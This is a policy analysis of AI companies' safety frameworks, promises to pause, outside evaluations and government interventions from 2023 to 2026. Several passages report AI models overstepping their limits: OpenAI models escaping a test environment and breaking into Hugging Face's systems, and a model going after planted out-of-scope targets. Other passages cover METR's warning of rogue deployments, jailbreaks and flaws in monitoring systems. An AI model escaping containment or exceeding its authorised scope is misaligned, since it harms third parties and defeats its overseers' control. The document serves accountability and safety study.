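Danger thresholds pushed companies to finish some safeguards before launch, but were much less effective at making them stop training or releasing models. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, before that promise had been fully tested. OpenAI did halt some training in the summer of 2026, but at least partly because its models had broken into another company's systems.

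### Claude Opus 4

The strongest evidence that thresholds create internal pressure comes from Claude Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic announced this on 22 May 2025 (Crouse 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Its policy required these safeguards for any model that crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that the requirement also applied if it had not yet determined that a model was well below that threshold.

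Anthropic could not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and it applied the safeguards while that was uncertain. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. It called the decision a precaution, but by its own account of the policy, the doubt alone was enough to make the safeguards compulsory.

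Anthropic's safeguards were substantial. Separate AI models called classifiers scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Other systems search for misuse afterwards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past all the defences. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

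The dates support Anthropic's claim that it did this work because of the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of defence against misuse: restricted access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Opus 4 had all four when it launched seven months later. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if this proved unnecessary. This is very close to Amodei's description at Bletchley of managers building a known future requirement into the launch schedule.

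The record on security is less favorable. On 14 May, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic amended a footnote listing the attackers its ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The list had explicitly named only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state (insiders are employees or others with access to the company's systems). The amended list covered all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

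Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been clarifying a standard it had always aimed at outside criminal groups. But it narrowed the standard just before declaring that the standard had been met, and it released the model on schedule. If Anthropic needed the change to launch on time, the threshold failed on security even though it worked on misuse. A dated list of the controls still missing in early May would show whether the change was needed.

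Anthropic had earlier made a smaller change to its rules to fit its practice. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better tests and posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months. The reason is sensible, and few companies would have admitted to such a short delay. But the change also shows how easily a company can rewrite a rule it wrote for itself.

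### OpenAI's High rating in biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High level if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have robust safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. The Critical level covers, among other things, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it also requires safeguards during development.

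In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI described the stronger safeguards, extra testing and security controls it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as its first High model in biology. Like Anthropic, it did so as a precaution, without proof that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI had rewritten the rule in April, two months before it described those preparations. It had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. The change was smaller than it sounds, because under the first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023), the company rated a model's risk after accounting for its safeguards. It could therefore already release a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. Under the new version, OpenAI asks directly whether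 the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The threshold plausibly made OpenAI start work on its biology safeguards sooner, since the company was preparing them before it gave any model the rating. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch if the safeguards had not been ready, because the company itself decides when they are sufficient and outsiders would see a launch either way.

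### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model more tightly, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for use in securing their software. It cited the model's sharp increase in hacking ability. It did not offer a model of the same class for general use until June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

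Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold for the model to cross, although this looks like a case of one being applied. According to GovAI, Anthropic had never made hacking a formal category in its policy. It had listed hacking only as a capability under "active assessment", and it removed that reference in February 2026. The April policy changes listed in the company's public log don't include restoring it.

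Anthropic therefore seems to have restricted Mythos on its own judgment. Years of working with thresholds may have made this easier, because the company already had staff and procedures for holding a model back. But the case is better evidence that a company can hold back a model without a threshold than that thresholds cause companies to do so. It also shows a weakness of deciding in advance which dangers count, since Anthropic's formal list omitted the most pressing one in 2026.

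### How the promises to pause changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. In April, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic added the undisputed point that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

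The earlier promise always had an exception, and the exception grew. GovAI traced it through the three main versions of the policy:

| Version | When Anthropic could use weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it |
| 2, October 2024 | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
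| 3, February 2026 | By default. Anthropic will adopt the more demanding safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead |

Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them. It also said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Under version 3, it starts from weaker safeguards and needs a reason to strengthen them.

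Anthropic still promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its rivals do. It also promises that if a model might be able to sabotage the systems it works on, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. But it has moved protection against theft by hostile states to a list of measures it recommends for the whole industry. These changes weakened what Anthropic had promised for more dangerous models, but not any safeguard already in use.

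One of those promises was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had identified and reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

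Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold. The remaining threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, is much harder to reach. Anthropic also no longer commits to making the detailed case. This is the closest match in Anthropic's record to what sceptics had predicted, because the company removed a threshold that it could barely say its model was below.

Still, the change did less to free Anthropic from its obligations than the timing suggests. The day it cleared Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and it had promised similar reports for later models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 also requires regular reports on the risks of all Anthropic's released models. The old rule would have required a firmer argument, but it would not have forced Anthropic to stop if it could make one.

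OpenAI kept a stronger written commitment. In 2023 it said it would develop a model further only if the risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. Since April 2025 it has promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also requires those safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

In April 2025 OpenAI also added a clause that would let it lower its requirements in response to a competitor's release. According to Fortune, OpenAI could release a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed and publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements.

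Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or release if a model approached a threshold before safeguards were ready. The company had added a comparison with competitors by December 2025. Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level if it could not reduce the danger. The Future of Life Institute's experts judged that both companies had since weakened these promises. Their judgment is about the wording of the promises, and doesn't show that either company later trained or released a model that its earlier framework would have stopped.

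### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. It says that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

Anthropic said in its announcement that it could have kept the old structure and complied easily by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a weak definition of a level that no model had reached would have drawn far less notice from outsiders than the missing promise to pause did.

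Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options once it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could do what they preferred, which was to drop the promise, explain why and tell the public more about the danger.

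They also liked the new risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed. If that decision depends partly on what rivals are doing, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that was more effective than its own and cost about the same.

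But Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have shown the world that a leading company considered the danger serious. They doubted that a report describing unacceptable risks but justifying a release anyway would cause the same reaction. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must get outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances.

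They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. This supports their view that the loss was small, but it also means the promise could not have put much pressure on rivals or governments, as it was originally meant to, because well-informed readers already doubted it.

Other critics reply, with good evidence, that Anthropic had promised more than it now admits. The company repeated its commitment "not to train or deploy" in its May 2025 report on Opus 4, seven months after it had broadened the competitor clause, without mentioning the exception in the same passage. Outsiders took the promise at face value. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical article from around the time of the Opus 4 launch, described the policy's core idea as a commitment not to release a model that was too risky until the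 company had taken sufficient precautions.

These critics think Anthropic's honesty in 2026 doesn't undo the impression it gave earlier. Employees, customers and officials may have trusted the company for more than two years because of a promise it later found unrealistic, and they have less reason to rely on its next one. GovAI raised the related objection that if Anthropic believes only joint action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it seems to have done so far.

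Anthropic and GovAI make a good case that the new policy describes more accurately what the company will do. The critics are addressing a different question, and they argue persuasively that a promise to stop restrains a company very little if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI faced the first real test of a promise to halt development. In July 2026 its models broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August a different model, Astra, approached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's own announcements give this order of events:

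- In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the ones it does well.
- On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- On 18 August it disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
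- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and said that the safeguards were good enough for release.

The threshold made a difference. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and Axios noted that the Preparedness Framework required this (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI used the definition of Critical it had published in April 2025 without loosening it first.

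OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research systems involved great cost and delayed research. The new monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Meeting the threshold therefore took more than a public statement.

But the threshold does not account for the whole pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI announced the formal Critical rating only after the largest run had restarted. The break-in and the early findings about Astra came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and OpenAI cited both when it explained why it had slowed down.

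It is also unclear whether OpenAI halted as much as it had promised. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only the activities that fell short of its new security controls, so some work on Astra continued. This could be consistent with the promise on a lenient reading, if the duty to halt had not started because OpenAI had not yet confirmed the rating, or if it ended once the company had set out the stricter controls. On a stricter reading, a list of measures in a blog post is not the Critical standard that the framework called for, and all development should have stopped until that standard existed. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the standard and the date its leaders approved it.

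The finished safeguards seem better than the ones they replaced. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model involved in the break-in. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and a model that behaves well in a simulation may not behave as well elsewhere.

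OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, beginning with a small group of testers. Later in September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Sceptics had expected companies to lower the bar in this situation. However, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny by then and would have had strong reasons to be careful even without a framework.

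In August OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that models were now approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, and that it mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI has good reason to revise it, because the break-in exposed dangers that arise during testing, which the old rules barely covered. It is unclear whether the next version will keep the duty to halt, now that OpenAI knows the consequences of halting.

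### The warnings inside OpenAI

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to ask for better precautions, saying the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

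This is strong evidence about one decision, because the newspaper saw the messages, but weaker evidence about OpenAI as a whole, because the account of what happened afterwards comes from two people who were not authorised to speak. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

OpenAI's own investigation supports part of the employees' account, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. So executives had rejected a general worry, and the company also failed to respond to specific evidence.

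A safety framework is supposed to give employees a rule they can cite in this situation. OpenAI had been treating some models as High in hacking since February 2026. At that level, its framework required stronger security, as well as safeguards against a misbehaving model before "large-scale internal deployment".

Yet OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models could use tools. It had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest. The tests that worried the employees may therefore have fallen outside the rule, in which case OpenAI could have complied with its framework and still been unprepared for the break-in. If the rule did apply, nobody enforced it when doing so could have delayed the schedule.

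If the first explanation is right, OpenAI put the threshold in the wrong place by paying more attention to release and everyday use than to testing. If the second is right, the mechanism failed more seriously, because the company knew what the rule required and put the deadline first. OpenAI could show which is right by disclosing whether the warnings reached its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework, and what the committee advised.

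Internal pressure also depends on employees being willing to object. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they feared OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information and had not abandoned the commitment. The public evidence doesn't settle why they were fired, but other employees may hesitate to raise concerns if they believe the researchers.

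### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to delay its next model. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the model's main training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

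Amodei's announcement is evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise. It gives little reason to think that thresholds constrain companies, because Anthropic presented the delay as a choice and did not say that a model had crossed a threshold. The delay fits Karnofsky's earlier argument that a company might do more for safety when it isn't under pressure to deny that its models are dangerous, but a single decision can't confirm that argument. Anthropic also remains free to shorten or end the delay.

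## Did outside testing change what companies did?

Outside testers from government institutes, universities and independent organisations got much better access to frontier models between 2023 and 2026 and found real problems. Companies fixed some, but the public can't tell what they did about most of the serious ones.

### Getting access

At Bletchley Park the companies only acknowledged that governments should test models before and after release. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started hiring anyway. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's staff as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

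The institute had more trouble getting access to models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let it test their new models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The Bletchley statement was so loosely worded that no company had clearly broken its word. In the Seoul pledge of May 2024, companies agreed only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

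In 2024, METR had to correct a similar misunderstanding about its own role. Some people believed it officially oversaw the leading companies and would warn the public about anything alarming. METR said it had done its early work under confidentiality agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

Access improved once written agreements specified who would test whose models. In August 2024 the American AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. It then worked with the British institute to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. These agreements were also voluntary. The summits deserve some credit for them because Britain and the United States both launched their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit.

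Outside testing still depended heavily on the company, as it did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given the British institute access only after releasing the model to the public in March, too late to affect the decision to launch. The 60 parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises wanted it to name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged Google DeepMind to spend more on outside tests for dangerous capabilities and to be more open about them.

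METR's reports give a rough idea of which companies cooperated. METR lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. No Google, Meta or xAI model is on the list, although xAI has given METR some access.

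Google and Meta did take part in a broader pilot exercise in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models themselves. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so testers who get only the release version can miss months of risk from internal use. METR now also lists Amazon as a partner in these pilots.

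In September 2026 Amodei promised an evaluation team "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Both companies also promised the White House that they would use outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic.

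On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the first phase fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI cited its promise to the White House in the announcement but left out Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may still widen the access.

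These offers go far beyond the pledges of 2023 and 2024. They also came after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which is a more obvious explanation than a statement from three years earlier.

Companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

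### What happened to 179 serious findings

The broadest evidence on what companies do with test results is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published on 18 November 2026. Its researchers collected outside evaluations of frontier models and looked for a public response to each serious problem. They narrowed the material in steps:

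| What they counted | Number | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Evaluations published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026 |
| Findings | 1,120 | Each distinct finding about frontier models in those reports |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks |
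| Significant risks | 179 | Adverse findings that also met criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| No adequate public response | 154 | Significant risks for which the company had documented no specific and proportionate fix |

The third step excluded most findings because they were not adverse. A test in which a named model gave real help with a weapon would count as adverse, but a report that a model had become better at mathematics would not, nor would a general argument that chatbots are easy to manipulate. The researchers judged hazards by the developers' own frameworks, so a company can't easily dismiss the findings by disputing what counts as a hazard.

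At the last step, 154 of the 179 significant risks, or 86 per cent, had no adequate public response. A response counted only if the company made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the change publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding.

Suppose an institute reports a way round a model's safeguards in May, and the company blocks it in June. If the company says nothing, or announces only that it has "improved safety", the study records no adequate response. Companies can have decent reasons to keep quiet, since details of a fix may help attackers find similar holes, but they also have worse ones, such as not wanting to admit that an outsider found what their own staff missed.

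The 86 per cent therefore measures missing public evidence, and the share of problems that companies left alone could be much lower. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. The study also had to start from published reports, so it would miss a flaw that a tester reported privately and the company fixed before launch. Companies had less than three months to respond publicly to the latest findings.

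The method could also make companies look more responsive to outside testing than they are. A company could credit a tester for a change it had already planned, and companies presumably feel the most pressure to answer findings that are published.

Governments also responded to few of the findings. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

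This is strong evidence that companies rarely explain what they do with outsiders' findings, but much weaker evidence that they ignore the findings. None of the pledges required companies to respond to each finding.

A public register could show whether companies acted on what outside testers found, without giving attackers much help. It would list each finding in general terms, with the date the company received it, the company's reply and whether the tester had checked the fix. Other industries already do something like this. America's National Transportation Safety Board can't force the transport department to adopt its recommendations, but the law requires the department to reply within 90 days.

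### Findings that led to fixes

Some companies have described such fixes themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to changes.

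Anthropic published a similar account at the same time. The two institutes had found several ways round its safeguards, and one kind of attack led Anthropic to restructure part of its defences. In both cases, outside testing worked as Sunak had hoped, with government experts finding what the companies had missed.

Security flaws are also the easiest kind of problem for outside testers to get fixed, because a tester can demonstrate the flaw, the company can reproduce it, and the repair seldom delays a product. In related work in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

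Outside review can also change a company's argument that a model is safe. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR published one review of the original text and another that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes. The order of events suggests that the review prompted some of those changes, though they were changes to the report's text.

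For this review, METR had good material that an ordinary reader of a system card would not have had. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions.

Testers have much more difficulty with dangers that nobody knows how to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to test whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model might do well on the available tests because the company had, in effect, trained it to pass them.

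In its exercise with the four companies, METR concluded that AI agents working inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning that they would run on their own without people knowing. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. The break-in wasn't the same as the danger METR described, and a warning about what is plausible at four companies is harder for an engineer to act on than a specific bug. But outside testers had identified a closely related danger in time, and OpenAI's precautions still failed.

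OpenAI then brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Such investigations are useful, but the governments at the summit had wanted outside testers to prevent accidents.

### Whom the testers depend on

METR doesn't accept payment for these evaluations, but it does accept free access to models and computing credits, and it can't do most of its work unless companies cooperate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, partly because Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government supervisor, Anthropic can end an arrangement that it made voluntarily, and so could the other companies in METR's pilots.

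If METR expected to lose next year's access over a harsh report, it might soften the report even if the company never asked it to. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and METR's warning about rogue deployments is some evidence against it. But the public would probably not find out if it had. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing to several years of access in advance and promising to publish their reasons if they ended it early.

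Personal ties are a second worry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. But AI evaluation is a small field, and the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked or studied with the people who built it.

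*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extended the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. It described overlapping boards, former AI company staff, and shared funding from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. The chief executive of one member organisation had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

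In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found large gaps in the forum's written standard for independence. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a salary with the company whose model they are testing. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the standard does not address the problem of future access.

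These criticisms suggest different biases. Friends and job offers could make an evaluator too kind to a company, whereas donors who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming results. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have also been attacked for the second reason. Using testers with different funders would be a better safeguard than searching for testers with no connections at all. But *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of donors, companies and governments supplies most of the visible funding, and that developers fund some of the testers who evaluate them.

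Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one, because its embedded staff can work only with what Anthropic lets them see.

The industry makes modest claims for outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presented third-party assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims or build confidence in them, for companies to use "where appropriate". That approach lets a company choose which claims to have checked. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

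### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The three dismissed safety researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work as openly as before. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

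Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was then investigating the Hugging Face break-in or had recently done so. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

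OpenAI gave a different account the next day. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say which information or policy it meant.

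Either side could be right on this evidence. A company that gives outsiders access to its systems needs rules about what staff may share, and an employee with good intentions can break them. But if the rules are unclear and engineers don't know which conversations with METR could get them fired, their safest choice is to answer only the exact question METR asked, and the testers may never learn where to look.

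OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks after the dismissals, so it had not rejected outside evaluation entirely. An independent lawyer could review the messages and the policy in force when the three sent them, then publish a conclusion without revealing what the messages said. OpenAI could help just as much by publishing the rules its staff must now follow when they talk to evaluators.

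### When the US government stepped in

In June 2026 the US government kept two companies' models off the open market, which no voluntary tester could do. Around 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5, the more capable hacking model behind it. The order barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic had to shut both down almost overnight, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

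The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Most of these promises resemble those on the White House list of 2023, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping Anthropic's best models offline.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was a request rather than an order, and it was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had already shown the government the models, and it limited the launch to about 20 organisations, according to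 *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

OpenAI's safety framework would not have required this. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that raised the concern, had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one. Tom's Hardware reported that Altman told staff this was not the company's "preferred long-term model" for releases.

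The wider launch came about two weeks later, on 9 July. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared it after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that OpenAI had never needed permission. That may be legally correct, but the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

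The GPT-5.6 case gives some support to the idea that voluntary testing prepared both the government and the companies. By 2026 the government had an institute experienced in testing frontier models, and companies were used to showing it their work before release. CAISI had announced wider agreements with companies in May, according to SEN-X (2026), an AI news digest. Without any of this, officials might have needed much longer than two weeks, or might have used export controls again.

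The Fable 5 case fits the other explanation better. The Commerce Department used a power unrelated to the pledges, and Anthropic's agreement to be tested did not protect it from a sudden shutdown. President Trump had told agencies on 2 June to build a framework for vetting models before release, but OpenAI said the framework still didn't exist when GPT-5.6 was ready. Officials were therefore making decisions before they had settled the rules that the years of voluntary testing were supposed to help them write.

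Government testing also had limits. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in the same month that the White House cleared the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Officials had worried about what customers might do with the model, but the break-in began in OpenAI's own testing environment, which a review before release might never examine.

The public can't judge whether the government's tests have improved since, because the framework the government later adopted is secret. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to see it and received 132 pages, but these revealed it only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). If the full text relies on tests that the institutes developed with companies from 2024 onwards, there will be much stronger evidence that the voluntary agreements helped make the framework possible.

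## Security, information sharing and content labelling

Labelling is the easiest of the three promises to check, because anyone can post an AI-generated picture on Instagram and see whether a label appears. It is much harder to find out whether companies warn each other about dangerous flaws, and harder still to learn how well a company guards its model weights. Audits of labelling have been discouraging. There is too little evidence about the other two promises to tell whether labelling still has the best record of the three, as it should if the sceptics were right that companies neglect what nobody can check.

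### Model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or bans. The White House signatories therefore promised to keep the weights of unreleased models in a suitably secure environment, limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, and set up a programme to detect insider threats.

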